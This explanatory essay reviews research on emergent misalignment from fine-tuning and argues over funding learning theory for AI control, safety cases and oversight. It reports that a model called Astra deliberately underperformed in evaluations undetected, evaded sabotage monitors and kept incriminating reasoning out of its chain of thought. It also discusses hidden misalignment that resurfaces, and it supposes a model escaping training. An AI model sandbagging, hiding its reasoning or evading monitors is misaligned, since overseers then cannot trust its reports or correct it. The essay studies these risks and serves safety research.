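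Some methods can predict which questions will get harmful answers without explaining why. Li and colleagues measured the distance between the activations for a test question and the average activations for the fine-tuning data, using the model as it was before fine-tuning. Across 12 combinations of model and dataset, questions closer to the data tended to receive more harmful answers after fine-tuning, with an average rank correlation of −0.73 between distance and harm. This figure overstates the accuracy for a single question, because the researchers averaged the scores of up to 20 questions at a time and reported the layer that worked best. Adding a random token to the end of a question could also change the average harm score by 50 points or more out of 100, and distance did not predict these changes.

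Lazy training theory gives a reason to expect a pattern like this. If fine-tuning stays close to the lazy regime, the neural tangent kernel determines how far each correction spreads, and distance between activations would be a crude substitute for the kernel. Nadaf came closer to the kernel calculation by estimating how far the first training step would shift the model towards misaligned answers on each of 75 groups of test questions. These estimates correlated at 0.77 to 0.80 with the shifts measured later in training, up to step 375.

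However, the method mostly identified questions on which the model changes easily, whatever the training data. The same calculation gave ordinary, harmless chat a higher score than insecure code. It did distinguish insecure code from the same code presented as educational, but the two scores differed by only about 7 percent. The method was therefore much better at predicting which questions a model would change on than which data would do harm.

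Mukherjee, Goel and colleagues (2026), in *Is Persona Generalization Predictable?*, found a regularity that covers the amount of harm. They fine-tuned five open models on bad advice about medicine or extreme sports and measured the share of unsafe answers on the training subject and on other subjects. They converted each share to a *probit*, which is its position on a bell curve in standard deviations: 16 percent becomes about −1, 50 percent becomes 0 and 84 percent about 1. For each pair of subjects, the results of different models and training settings fell close to one straight line,

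probit of the rate elsewhere = α + β × probit of the rate on the training subject.

Changing the learning rate, weight decay or length of training mostly moved a model along the line, so less harm elsewhere came with less learning of the intended behaviour. Changing which layers could learn altered the line's slope, β. With medical training and do-it-yourself questions, β was 0.63 when only the first three layers learned and 0.37 when only the last three did. For example, if further training raised the share of unsafe medical answers from 50 to 84 percent, a share of unsafe do-it-yourself answers that started at 16 percent would rise to about 36 percent with the steeper slope and 26 percent with the shallower one.

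This gives control over how far a behaviour spreads, and the later layers had the lower slope in all ten pairs of subjects. But finding the line for each pair requires training and testing several models. When Mukherjee and colleagues used the line to predict the results of a model left out of the fit, it typically explained about two-thirds of the variation in unsafe answers. Sycophancy, or excessive flattery and agreement, spread almost fully to other subjects whichever layers learned it, and nobody has explained why it behaves differently.

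*The Persona Hierarchy Model* (2026) compares 120 models fine-tuned under various system prompts. The trained behaviour tended to spread less to other prompts when the training prompt had moved the model further from its default persona. Researchers can measure this distance beforehand.

### Reversing the change, or hiding it

The misalignment initially seemed easy to undo. Wang and colleagues took a model trained on insecure code and trained it for 35 more steps on secure code, after which only 0.1 percent of its answers were misaligned. Training it on correct health advice instead reduced the rate to 0.5 percent, but left the model more likely to write insecure code than the secure-code training did.

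However, a low misalignment score on general questions may be misleading. *Knowingly Wrong* describes experiments by Dubiński and colleagues (2026) in which harmless fine-tuning, or diluting the bad data with good data, hid the misalignment from general tests, but it returned when prompts resembled the original training context. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) attributes much of the apparent ease of re-alignment to differences in the length of the training answers. With answers of similar length, models could again go through repeated cycles of misalignment and re-alignment.

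Prevention during training may be more reliable. In *Transplanting, inverting, and preventing a misalignment persona* (2026), Casademunt and colleagues cut the effect of insecure code roughly tenfold in Qwen2.5-Coder-32B by blocking selected directions during fine-tuning. The benefit remained after they removed the block.

### How far the effect reaches

Researchers have reproduced emergent misalignment in many models, including reasoning models and open models with as few as half a billion parameters. Betley and colleagues found it almost absent in weaker OpenAI models, and cite work in which it was more common in larger models in the Qwen and Llama families but not in Gemma. Li and colleagues found it in more recent open models with around 30 billion parameters, including Qwen3.5-27B. None of these experiments tested the leading commercial models of 2026, so it is unclear whether the effect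 has continued to grow with capability.

The size of the effect is less certain than its existence. In Nadaf's own fine-tuning runs on the 14-billion-parameter Qwen model, insecure code led to misaligned answers 1.8 to 5.2 percent of the time, while the educational version, which should have been harmless, led to them 4.5 to 8.0 percent of the time. The result of the original experiment's most informative control therefore did not replicate in this smaller model. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) adds that the rate depends on the judge, the threshold and the questions, and that models with similar rates can misbehave in very different ways.

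Most of the training data are also synthetic. When Wang and colleagues fine-tuned models on human-written data, they saw broad misalignment only if the model had become slightly incoherent or was slightly misaligned to begin with. Zhang and colleagues, however, got broad misalignment from real chemistry answers on a question-and-answer site. The most downvoted answers caused more of it, but even the most upvoted ones caused some. Bad intentions in the data can't explain the misalignment from upvoted answers, which may be closer to the general damage that fine-tuning does to earlier safety training.

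### What a theory would need

The earlier theories help explain emergent misalignment in hindsight, but none of them specifies in advance which data will shift which traits. Deep linear networks learn strong patterns first, and *A Unified Stability Analysis of SAM vs SGD* (2025) reviews a proof that, under certain conditions, lazy training of a network with one infinitely wide hidden layer finds solutions that depend on only a few directions in the input. A single "bad adviser" direction that fits every training example is simple in this sense. But "write insecure code" is also a simple rule, so if the model had learned only that, a bias towards simplicity would have explained the result just as well.

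*The Geometry of Alignment Collapse* (2026) gives a formal condition for a related problem, in which fine-tuning on harmless material such as mathematics weakens a model's safeguards. Training may start at right angles to the directions that safety depends on, then curve towards them. The condition covers the loss of safeguards but not which new traits will appear.

To predict those traits, a theory would need to describe the fine-tuning data in terms of the features the model already has. The description would have to include what an answer implies about its author. Counting words would not be enough, because the insecure and educational datasets contain nearly the same code.

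The theory would also need to describe the structure of the pre-training data, where the model learned which traits go together. In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) searched a million web documents for text that activates the features behind misalignment in four open models. They found recurring stories about villains, domination and harmful agency. This is a start, but the search began with features they had already found. For word vectors, Karkada and colleagues could calculate the learned patterns from a table of how often words occur together. The equivalent here would be a table of how often traits occur together in one author or character, such as how often someone who gives reckless medical advice also praises violence. Nobody has such a table or an agreed list of traits to put in it.

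Finally, the theory would have to explain how the training set-up turns these associations into a change in behaviour, including why the choice of layers matters for unsafe advice but not for sycophancy. A fair test would use new datasets, some harmful and some that only look harmful. Before anyone trained on them, the theory would have to predict which traits each dataset would shift, by how much, and which datasets would have no broad effect.

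## The case for funding basic theory as a means of control

Nobody can yet predict how a new training set will change a model's general behaviour. The research that might make this possible doesn't lead to a product, so someone has to decide whether to fund it. Mikhail Belkin, one of the researchers behind the recursive feature machine, argues for such research in his essay *The necessity of machine learning theory in mitigating AI risk*. Imbue's *Can we develop theoretical explanations for today's AI systems?* (2023) quotes the essay's main claim, that a fundamental mathematical theory of deep learning is "a prerequisite for managing risk". Belkin uses "theory" as physicists and engineers do. He wants researchers to find quantities they can measure precisely and describe the patterns in them mathematically, but he does not insist on rigorous theorems.

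Spelled out, the case for funding has four premises:

1. Powerful AI systems need stronger assurance than a record of good behaviour.
2. Tests cannot give that assurance for situations nobody has tested.
3. A theory of how networks learn could.
4. Companies will not pay for enough of this theory themselves.

If all four hold, governments and charitable foundations have a reason to pay.

### When a good record is enough

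People rely on many things that nobody can explain. In *Intellectual Debt*, the legal scholar Jonathan Zittrain (2022) gives the example of aspirin, which chemists discovered in 1897 and which, by his account, nobody explained until 1995. The leaflet for modafinil, a drug that keeps people awake, still lists its mechanism as unknown. Zittrain calls the gap between knowing that something works and knowing why *intellectual debt*. This debt can be worth taking on. It would be foolish to refuse a life-saving drug because its mechanism was unknown, and nobody needs a theory of how a network invents pizza recipes in order to use it. But he worries that machine learning lets society run up this debt in many fields at once, including some where mistakes can do serious harm.

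Drugs are a strong counterexample to the first premise, because regulators approve them based on trials alone. But drug trials have some advantages. Participants resemble later patients, the drug stays the same after approval, and harm usually reaches patients one at a time, so doctors can notice it and stop prescribing. Advanced AI models lack some of these. According to OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), GPT-6 Astra can, with the right tools and access, find unknown security flaws and develop ways to exploit them across many well-protected systems, without a person guiding each step. A single serious failure of such a model could do great damage before anyone withdrew it. The first premise therefore seems right for systems whose rare failures would be severe and hard to undo, but too strong for most others.

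### What a clean test record proves

Suppose a model attempts n tasks, drawn at random from those it will be given in use, and never misbehaves. If it misbehaved on a fraction r of such tasks, the chance of this result would be (1 − r)^n, or about e^(−rn). This chance is below 5 percent when r exceeds 3/n, so a tester can be 95 percent confident that the model's rate of misbehavior is lower than 3/n.

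In a simulation of more than 54,000 of OpenAI's internal programming tasks, Astra drew about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Even if it had drawn none, the result would have ruled out only failure rates above about 1 in 18,000. A model that performs a million tasks a day could still fail about 55 times a day. Ruling out a rate above 1 in 100 million would take 300 million tests without a failure.

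The formula also holds only if the test tasks are a fair sample of later ones, and an attacker can make sure they are not. Zittrain describes how students at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology altered a cat photograph's pixels too slightly for people to notice, yet Google's image classifier classified it as guacamole with complete confidence. A tester picking photographs at random would almost never find such a picture.

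Unusual tasks can have the same effect without any attacker. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes how the company paused internal access to a model trained for long tasks after it failed in ways that existing evaluations had not captured. OpenAI turned those failures into new evaluations, improved the model and its monitoring, and then restored limited access. It took the episode as support for *iterative deployment*, the practice of releasing a system in steps and learning from what goes wrong. This is a serious alternative to theory and seems to have worked here, but it requires the first failure of each kind to be small enough to learn from.

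Vanessa Kosoy, who works on mathematical theories of learning agents, gives another reason to distrust observed trends. In an interview with Will Petillo, she argues that a trend can continue right up to a phase transition and then break, and that only a theory could predict such a break beyond the tested range. The modular-addition network is a small example, since extrapolating its nearly flat test loss at epoch 9,000 would have missed the sudden change soon after.

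More testing of the same kind does not solve this problem, because networks that perform equally well in training can generalise differently, as *You Are What You Eat* (2025) emphasises. Hoogland (2025) points out in *Singular Learning Theory and AI Safety* that two models can reach the same loss in different ways. Two models that behave identically on all the training data can also behave differently in the real world and, in the worst case, one is well behaved while the other only pretends to be.

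Still, the second premise goes too far if it means that we can learn nothing about untested cases from tests. The mango network rejects a fruit whose colour and softness add up to 1.5. Since we know that the score only falls as that sum rises further, this one test covers every riper mango. Without that knowledge, even a thousand tests would leave us unsure about the next mango. A bridge engineer's load test is informative for the same reason. How much we can learn from tests therefore depends on what connects the tested cases to the rest, and for large networks very little does.

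### When written reasoning becomes less useful

Developers have evidence besides a model's actions. Many models write out their reasoning, called a *chain of thought*, before they answer, and a second system can check this text for signs of bad intent.

OpenAI reports that this evidence became weaker with Astra. The model has more control than GPT-5.6 Sol over what it writes in its chain of thought, and is less likely to include incriminating information there. When testers pushed it to evade monitoring, it could deliberately underperform in evaluations without being detected, and it sometimes got past the company's internal monitors on sabotage tasks. OpenAI found no sign of messages hidden in innocent-looking text. It also stresses that the findings come largely from tests in which the model was told to evade monitors, and that Astra did better than Sol on its alignment evaluations.

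Both results can be true. But a developer would like to confirm a good alignment score by reading the model's reasoning, and that check has become less reliable while the score has improved. OpenAI itself concludes that it needs ways to audit models beyond reading the chain of thought.

The problem may grow beyond any one model. Fortune (2026) reported that Astra uses looped transformers, which pass activations through the same layers repeatedly, so the model can do more of its reasoning without writing it down. The safety experts it quoted were less worried about Astra itself than about other companies following and going further, until nobody could read a model's reasoning steps at all. If that happens, oversight will depend more on reading activations, where the lack of a definition of a feature matters most.

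### What theory could add

Advocates of theory do not all want the same kind. Belkin, and Simon and colleagues, want a theory of how networks learn. Simon and colleagues give two safety reasons. The first is that governments will probably have to regulate AI, and it is difficult to regulate something nobody can describe clearly. The second is that a theory of training could put mechanistic interpretability on firmer ground. Researchers in that field commonly assume that features are directions, that a mechanism sits in an identifiable part of the network, that each feature matters for only a few inputs, and that complicated computations consist of simpler ones. A theory could show when these assumptions hold. A monitor can easily go wrong if its designers take them for granted, as the circle of weekdays and the pentagon of overlapping features show.

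Kosoy wants a theory of agents, meaning systems that learn about the world and plan to achieve goals, whatever they are built from. She considers deep learning too poorly understood to build on at present. Her aim is to define mathematically what it means for an agent to be aligned with human values, then find algorithms that researchers can prove safe, or at least support with well-tested conjectures, as in cryptography. She told Petillo that this work could combine with a future theory of deep learning, lead to new kinds of AI that people understand from the start, or supply simple models from which designers of ordinary networks could reason by analogy. A complete theory of training could predict a model's goals without defining which goals are acceptable, so the two programmes address different questions.

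The third premise is weak on rare cases. Learning mechanics aims to predict typical behaviour, but a developer may fear one disastrous action in a million tasks, which an average would not reveal. Other engineers handle this problem with a safety margin. An approximate theory is good enough for a boiler maker who knows to within 20 percent the pressure at which a plate will tear and sets the safety valve to open at a quarter of it. To apply a similar margin to a network, developers would need a quantity that measures how far the model is from misbehaving and changes gradually as the danger approaches. The progress measures for modular addition come close to this, but researchers derived them from a network they had already reverse-engineered.

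Even a good theory of single networks would not resolve Zittrain's worry about how systems interact. In 2011, two booksellers on Amazon were pricing a book about flies by formula. One charged 99.83 percent of the other's price, and the other charged 127.059 percent of the first one's. Each round of changes multiplied the price by about 1.27, until it passed 1.7 million dollars. Both formulas were completely transparent, and the problem came from their interaction. Zittrain expects interactions among thousands of learned systems to be much less predictable.

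### Boilers, bridges and aircraft

Advocates often point to older technologies that people first developed by trial and error and later explained with theory. The history supports their argument only in part, and in different ways for each technology.

Steam engines worked long before anyone understood heat. Hoogland describes a steam packet whose boiler exploded at Norwich in 1817, killing ten people. A House of Commons committee investigated and recommended wrought iron instead of cast iron, safety valves, and pressure tests. Hoogland compares these measures with today's AI guardrails and tests for dangerous capabilities, and hopes that something like thermodynamics will follow. Sadi Carnot published his analysis of heat engines in 1824, and Rudolf Clausius and Lord Kelvin stated the laws of thermodynamics around 1850.

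But thermodynamics mainly explained how much work an engine could get out of its fuel. Boilers burst because of weak plates, corrosion, low water and stuck valves, and they kept bursting for decades after 1850. The remedies were mostly inspection, insurance and standards, such as the American law of 1852 that tightened the inspection of steamboats, and the boiler code that American mechanical engineers published in 1915. Research on boilers themselves also helped. In the 1830s, the Franklin Institute in Philadelphia used federal money to test popular explanations for the explosions, and rejected the idea that overheated boilers turned water into an explosive gas. This supports publicly funded science, though of a more directed kind than Belkin has in mind. Simon and colleagues use the steam engine to make a more modest point, that a technology can lead to a science which explains far more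 than the technology.

Masons also built arch bridges for centuries without a theory, using rules of proportion. In the nineteenth century, engineers learned to calculate the forces in each part of an iron bridge, which let them build new shapes and longer spans without relying on trial and error. But theory can also encourage people to go beyond what they understand. The designers of the Tacoma Narrows Bridge used an advanced theory of how suspension bridges carry steady loads to justify an unusually slender deck. The theory did not cover how wind could make the deck twist, and the bridge collapsed in November 1940, four months after it opened. Engineers then combined wind-tunnel tests with a better theory.

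Experiment also came before theory in aviation. The Wright brothers tested wing shapes in a wind tunnel in 1901 and flew in 1903, but Ludwig Prandtl didn't publish his theory of wings until 1918. Simon and colleagues note that aerodynamics later improved the design of aircraft. Theory now helps with safety too. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, notes that engineers can use tools such as control theory, the mathematics of keeping a system stable, to validate that aircraft and cars have an extremely low chance of failure. It adds that machine learning has no equivalent.

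The de Havilland Comet, the first jet airliner, shows how testing can mislead people who do not understand what they are testing. A section of its fuselage survived about 18,000 pressure cycles in the laboratory, but in 1954 two Comets broke up in the air after roughly 1,290 and 900 flights. The test section had earlier undergone a much higher pressure, which altered the metal around its weak points and inadvertently made it last longer than the fuselages in service. Investigators established the cause largely through another test, repeatedly pressurising a whole aircraft in a tank of water until it failed.

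A mature theory does not protect against poor judgement, either. The aerodynamics of the Boeing 737 Max were well understood. Zittrain attributes its two crashes to a series of hasty fixes, in which Boeing fitted more powerful engines to an old design and used software to correct the nose's tendency to rise.

### Where networks differ from machines

Neural networks should be easier to study than boilers in one respect. Researchers can record everything inside a network, copy it exactly and repeat its failure as often as they like, which engineers could not do with an exploded boiler.

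Other differences make AI harder to control than boilers. Every boiler maker knew that too much pressure was dangerous, and pressure is a single quantity that a gauge can measure in agreed units. Deception has no unit, or even an agreed definition. Iron also keeps its properties from one boiler to the next, whereas a larger or newly trained model may have abilities that its predecessor lacked. And a burst boiler is obvious, but testers deceived by a model will think it has passed.

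The most important difference is that a neural network, unlike steam, can respond to inspection. Astra could hide deliberately poor performance when testers asked it to, and attackers look for a model's weak points. A theory of networks would therefore have to cover how a network behaves under examination as well as its strength. This problem did not arise in control theory or thermodynamics, so their success is weak evidence that a theory of learning can solve it.

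### What theory could add to a safety case

A *safety case* is a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to use in a given setting. The method comes from safety-critical industries, as Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026) note in *Clear, Compelling Arguments*. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) proposed using it for AI, on the principle that developers should be able to explain why they think their systems are safe enough to develop or deploy. The paper counts training as part of development.

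OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published in September 2026, argues that any frontier run of reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding good results, should continue only if it has structured safety documentation. The company aspires for these documents to amount to full safety cases, but concedes that matching the rigour of aviation or nuclear power will be difficult because new complexity emerges at each level of capability. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) lists safety cases among the processes the company has since introduced.

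Suppose a developer wants to show that a model will not try to escape from its training environment over the next month of training. The argument needs at least four steps:

- The model does not try to escape in tests.
- The tests resemble the conditions of training.
- If it did try, a monitor would notice in time.
- Another month of training will not change any of this.

Tests establish the first step and part of the third. Nobody can test the last step, because it concerns a model that does not exist yet. A theory of training would be most valuable here, since it might set an upper bound on how much a month of training on a given kind of data can change a given behaviour. The kernel calculations for emergent misalignment were an attempt at something similar, but they could not reliably identify harmful data. Theory could also support the third step by showing when a direction that represents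 "escape" before the extra training still represents it afterwards.

No existing theory can do either for a frontier model, but theory can already expose weak arguments, which is easier. If a developer claims to have listed every feature in a layer because the list is as long as the layer is wide, the pentagon, in which a network represents five features in two dimensions, refutes that reasoning. Reviewers who know such results can reject bad safety cases now, even though no one can yet write a good one.

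Safety cases can also fail through human error. A British Nimrod patrol aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan in 2006, and all 14 people on board died. An official review found that its safety case was careless and full of errors, and that the people responsible had assumed from the start that the aircraft was safe. These failures were not caused by a flaw in the theory of aircraft. Even with a better theory of neural networks, safety cases would still need reviewers who were free to reject them.

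### Why companies might pay too little

The economic argument for funding basic theory is that its results are hard to keep private and may take decades to pay off. A company that finances the work bears the whole cost but shares the benefit with its rivals. Some advocates hope this openness will also limit monopoly.

Competition also gives AI companies little reason to wait for an explanation of something that already works. In an interview for WBOI's *OpenAI stops training latests models, citing safety concerns* (2026), Helen Toner, who heads CSET and once sat on OpenAI's board, said that there was no settled science of developing AI safely and that the companies were improvising while racing each other. Zittrain thinks industry may be content with answers that lack theory. He adds that companies hold much of the data academics would need to supply the theory, and that public funders who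 reward answers may draw universities away from explanation too.

But companies do pay for some theory. Greg Yang and Edward Hu developed μP largely at Microsoft, and Anthropic employed most of the researchers behind the toy models of superposition. Both subjects were close to the companies' own needs, because μP bears on the cost of training and superposition on how models can be inspected. The fourth premise is therefore more convincing in a narrower form, which is that companies will tend to neglect theory that mainly benefits other people or that might show a product to be unsafe.

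Other measures could supplement grants. Zittrain proposes a public "balance sheet" of intellectual debt, which would record where society relies on answers that nobody can explain. He also suggests that academics might get access to the secret data and algorithms of widely used systems, through copies held in trust. He compares this with patents, which protect an invention only if the inventor discloses it. Such access could help theorists as much as a grant, since many now work on small models partly because they cannot study the large ones.

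### Who pays now

Most dedicated funding for basic theory comes in awards of a few million dollars a year. In 2020, the US National Science Foundation (NSF) and the Simons Foundation, a private charity that supports mathematics and basic science, set up two collaborations on the foundations of deep learning, each funded with about $10 million over five years. UC San Diego's *How Do Neural Networks Learn?* lists one of them among the funders of work on the neural feature ansatz. In the same article, Belkin says that technology has "outpaced theory by a huge amount".

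Simon and colleagues name two organisations that help to sustain the physics approach. The NSF's institute for artificial intelligence and fundamental interactions began in 2020 with about 20 million dollars over five years. The Simons collaboration on the physics of learning and neural computation began in 2025. Simons Foundation collaborations of this type normally receive up to 2 million dollars a year for an initial four years. Belkin belongs to another NSF institute, for learning and optimisation, which received about 20 million dollars over five years from 2021. Only part of the money for the two NSF institutes goes to the theory of learning, because the first also applies AI to physics and the second also works on chips, robots and communication networks.

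Other programmes fund theory as one means of reaching a safety goal. In 2024 DARPA, the research agency of the US Department of Defense, announced Artificial Intelligence Quantified, which seeks mathematical guarantees about what an AI system can and cannot do. This aim is closer to assurance than most of learning mechanics is. The UK AI Security Institute launched its Alignment Project in July 2025 with about 15 million pounds and partners including Anthropic and Amazon Web Services. The project offers grants of up to a million pounds for work ranging from complexity theory to experiments on language models, so only some of it counts as basic theory.

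Applied safety work also includes companies' testing and monitoring of their own products. OpenAI, for example, says that it monitors all external use of Astra that involves tools, and that this takes a significant amount of computing power. Such spending protects people now, but it does little to explain how a model came to need monitoring.

The two collaborations of 2020, the two NSF institutes and the newer Simons collaboration would together have provided about 14 million dollars in a year if they had all run at the same time. Large technology companies invest hundreds of billions of dollars a year, much of it in data centres for AI. The five awards would equal 70 dollars for every million dollars of a 200 billion dollar investment. The comparison is unfair in some ways, since chips and buildings cost far more than mathematicians, and the total leaves out university salaries and the companies'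 own researchers. Still, a large increase in theory funding would be cheap by the industry's standards.

It does not show that a larger budget would produce proportionally more results. When Petillo asked Kosoy what she would change, she said the field first needs more theorists. If she is right, new money will achieve much more if it is spent on training people than if universities and companies use it to compete for the few who already do this work.

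## The objection that funding theory is wasteful

Funding theory can be a waste of money even if it is cheap by the industry's standards. Critics argue that theory has a poor record, that it cannot be used to judge any particular model, that it will come too late, and that AI systems will soon do the work for less. Funders also have to consider what else the money could buy.

### What practitioners have got from theory

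The complaint about the record is old. In December 2017, Ali Rahimi of Google and Ben Recht received an award at NIPS, a leading conference now called NeurIPS, for an earlier paper on kernel methods. Synced's *LeCun vs Rahimi* (2017) reported that Rahimi used the occasion to say machine learning had "become alchemy". He meant that researchers were collecting tricks that worked well but nobody understood.

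In *My take on Ali Rahimi's "Test of Time" award talk at NIPS*, Yann LeCun, who then led AI research at Facebook, called this insulting and wrong. He argued that useful devices have almost always come before the theory that explains them, as the telescope came before the theory of optics. In his view, theorists naturally study simple things and take up a complicated one only once it matters in practice.

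LeCun also argued that demanding theory had done harm. Nobody could guarantee that training a neural network would converge, so the field dropped networks for more than ten years in favour of methods it could prove things about, even though networks already worked well. He compared this to looking for lost car keys under a street light after dropping them somewhere else.

His history leaves out important cases in which theory came first. Alan Turing described a universal computing machine in 1936, before anyone had built an electronic computer. Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman proposed public-key encryption in 1976, before anyone had published a complete scheme. *Looking for car keys under the streetlight* (2018), a Windows on Theory commentary on the exchange, compares cryptography before Diffie, Hellman and Claude Shannon to alchemy. Cryptography may be a better precedent for AI safety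 than the telescope, because a cipher has to withstand people who are trying to break it.

Rahimi wanted something different from what LeCun was attacking. In *Response to Yann LeCun*, he wrote that "math for math's sake won't help" and that alchemical methods were important. He asked for simple experiments and simple theorems about small building blocks, so that newcomers could learn what experts knew only by intuition. In *An Addendum to Alchemy* (2017), he and Recht added that the most important part of rigour was better experiments, not more mathematical theory.

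They gave an example of what goes wrong without such experiments. Engineers adjust a network's architecture until the usual training method works on it. A faster method may then do worse on new data because the architecture suits the usual one, so comparing the two on that network shows little about which is better in general.

Nearly a decade later, Simon and colleagues concede that theory still plays little role in everyday practice. Critics of their paper add that most of the successes it cites explain patterns that experiments had already found. Theorists also had sophisticated mathematics in 2016, but it did not help much with the networks that followed. Even μP, the main exception, follows from a toy model. The critics' strongest example is superposition. The toy models behind it needed far less mathematics than the proofs behind μP, but they encouraged the use of sparse autoencoders,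 which critics say at least one leading company uses in production.

In reply, Simon and colleagues point to "local theories", which explain one small part of deep learning and are useful without a theory of the whole. They list scaling laws, rules for setting hyperparameters, some newer optimisers, and methods based on the neural tangent kernel for tracing a model's output to its training data. Scaling laws are a weaker example, since theory didn't produce them. The tracing methods are more relevant to control, since a developer who finds an unwanted behaviour would like to know which training texts caused it.

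Simon and colleagues also give reasons to expect better results from now on. Theorists have many new phenomena to explain in large networks, they can test ideas quickly, and researchers have joined them from physics, mathematics and neuroscience. These are stronger reasons to expect that theorists will explain more than to expect that engineers will use the explanations.

The superposition example is a reason not to fund difficult mathematics when a simple model would do, but it is not an objection to funding theory in general. Simon and colleagues give young researchers similar advice, and warn that conference reviewers tend to reward technical complexity and undervalue simplicity. A funder who relies on the same reviewers could easily fund needlessly complex work.

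Trial and error improved the performance of networks because each attempt produced a score, so engineers could keep what worked without understanding it. Rare or concealed failures produce no such score, so experience with performance is a poor guide to this part of safety. Critics can answer that if theory struggled where results were easy to check, it will probably struggle more where they are hard to check. That seems right about theory's odds of success, but it does not make trial and error any better at finding failures that produce no signal.

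### Averages and audits

A theory could be correct and still be the wrong kind for an auditor, who has one model to examine. Learning mechanics aims to predict coarse statistics of typical training runs, and critics point out that it does not try to work out which algorithm a particular network has learned. Even for modular addition, theorists can't predict from the data alone which frequency a given unit will carry.

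Simon and colleagues accept that their theory is too far from meaning to do this alone. They reply that identifying the right basic objects often makes practical questions easier to ask. Electromagnetism, for instance, doesn't describe a particular patient's lungs, but it made possible the X-ray machine a doctor uses to examine them. They hope that learning mechanics will similarly give interpretability researchers better instruments. Simon told Imbue that quantum physics alone can hardly explain thought, but that explaining why neurons fire requires atomic physics.

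Averages can also help an auditor more directly. Suppose a detector for some dangerous concept catches 90 percent of the models that have it and gives a false alarm for 1 percent of those that don't. An alarm is correct only about 8 percent of the time if one training run in a thousand produces the concept, but about 91 percent of the time if one in ten does. Even an auditor examining a single model therefore needs to know how often such training produces the concept to interpret an alarm. Developers can't measure this rate by training a frontier model a thousand times, so a theory of typical runs would be valuable.

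The detector itself still has to come from other work. The objection is therefore strong against any proposal to use a theory of training instead of examining models, but weak against funding both.

Other critics think theorists are studying the wrong subject, because deep learning works with many architectures and so the data may explain most of its success. The lack of practical results from theories of training is evidence for this view. Simon and colleagues answer that theory must cover both training and data. The *no-free-lunch theorem*, a result from the 1990s, supports them by showing that no learning method does better than any other when averaged over all possible tasks. A method therefore succeeds only when it suits the structure of its data, so explaining its success requires describing the method as well as the data.

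Still, the theory of data is less developed. Writing a sonnet is clearly more like writing a limerick than like balancing a chemical equation, but no theory can derive this from the three training sets. Predictions about how fine-tuning on one task affects others depend on this kind of similarity. The most successful predictions so far about which concepts a model will learn are for word vectors, and they came from a careful analysis of text. This suggests that funders should give more weight to theories of data than the field has.

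### A decade may be too long

Simon and colleagues expect their ten open problems to be solvable in the next decade, and Simon told Imbue that he hoped for something like a comprehensive theory in about the same time. This timeline may be optimistic. They write in their paper that major sciences have usually taken at least several decades to develop, and that working up to language models will take considerable time.

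Some forecasters think that AI will transform research long before then. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group led by the former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo, tracks a milestone it calls the Automated Coder, the point at which a leading company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for software engineering. In April 2026, the group's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved Kokotajlo's median date for this milestone from late 2029 to mid-2028, and his colleague Eli Lifland's by a similar amount. In August the group reported that its timelines had shortened slightly again, and that it was somewhat more confident in them because it had improved its model and had more evidence. A further update in November was titled *Looks Like the Intelligence Explosion Will Happen in 2027 After All*.

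The experts surveyed by the Forecasting Research Institute expect a much longer wait. In *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (June 2026), the median expert gave an 80 percent chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that artificial general intelligence exists. If it does arrive by then, the median date was 2050 for experts and 2047 for superforecasters, who have unusually good records of prediction. Combining the experts' two medians gives roughly a 60 percent chance that it will not have arrived by 2050.

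The forecasts concern different events, so they disagree less than their dates suggest. The institute's definition requires AI to outperform a professional at the 90th percentile in every occupation that is mainly non-physical. A company could automate its programming many years before that. The institute has also said that recent benchmark results suggest its median expert is substantially underestimating progress. Automated programming matters more to a funder of theory, because it could greatly change AI research even if lawyers and accountants kept their jobs.

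A short timeline lowers the value of slow research but doesn't necessarily eliminate it. Suppose a funder thinks there is an even chance that a theory will come too late, which would make it worthless. The expected benefit then halves. A programme that would otherwise return three times its cost is still expected to return one and a half times, but one that would have returned one and a half times is now expected to return only three quarters of its cost. Someone who is almost certain that AI will take over research by 2028 should apply a much larger discount.

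This calculation undervalues theory by treating it as useful only when complete. A better way to choose hyperparameters helped engineers without requiring any theory of features, and a proof that a monitoring method fails under certain conditions would be useful as soon as it was published. However, if dangerous systems may arrive within two years, measures that work now become more valuable to a funder than they would be on a longer timeline, and slow research becomes less valuable.

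The objection is therefore strongest against programmes whose benefits all come at the end. A grant for a comprehensive theory in 2036 is hard to defend to someone who expects automated research in 2028. A grant that should yield a testable result each year is easier, because the funder can stop or redirect it.

### Leaving the work to AI

If AI systems will soon be able to do theory, paying people to do it slowly now may make little sense. The best evidence for this view comes from mathematics. In *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* (October 2026), OpenAI published 722 manuscripts written by a model it had not released. Many came with proofs in Lean, a language that lets a computer check each step. OpenAI warned that the results without Lean proofs could contain errors. Safety research is also being automated, as in Chen Yueh-Han and colleagues' August 2026 work on Anthropic's automated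 alignment researchers.

Even so, a theory of deep learning may be harder to automate than a proof. A computer can check that a conclusion follows from its assumptions, but not that the assumptions describe a real network. Much of the difficulty in this field is choosing what to measure and how to define it, and a valid theorem about features might rest on the wrong definition of a feature.

Experiments on open-ended research support the same conclusion. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (July 2026), Kirgis and colleagues gave agents based on Claude Opus 4.8 the questions behind two unpublished NeurIPS papers. The agents did all the engineering, but the original authors rejected both results. Repeating one of the projects with GPT-5.6 Sol produced a similar outcome. Two projects are a small sample, and more capable models have appeared since, so this is evidence about mid-2026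 rather than a lasting limit. It suggests that AI took over running experiments before it could reliably turn them into research that specialists accept.

Simon and colleagues also doubt that AI working alone will suddenly solve the theory of deep learning. They expect a transitional period in which experts make the breakthroughs with AI's help. If they are right, automation could make funding people more worthwhile for a time, since one theorist with capable AI agents could test many more ideas. It could also be a reason to wait and buy the same results later for less. But theorists take years to train, so a funder who waits may find few people left who can judge those results.

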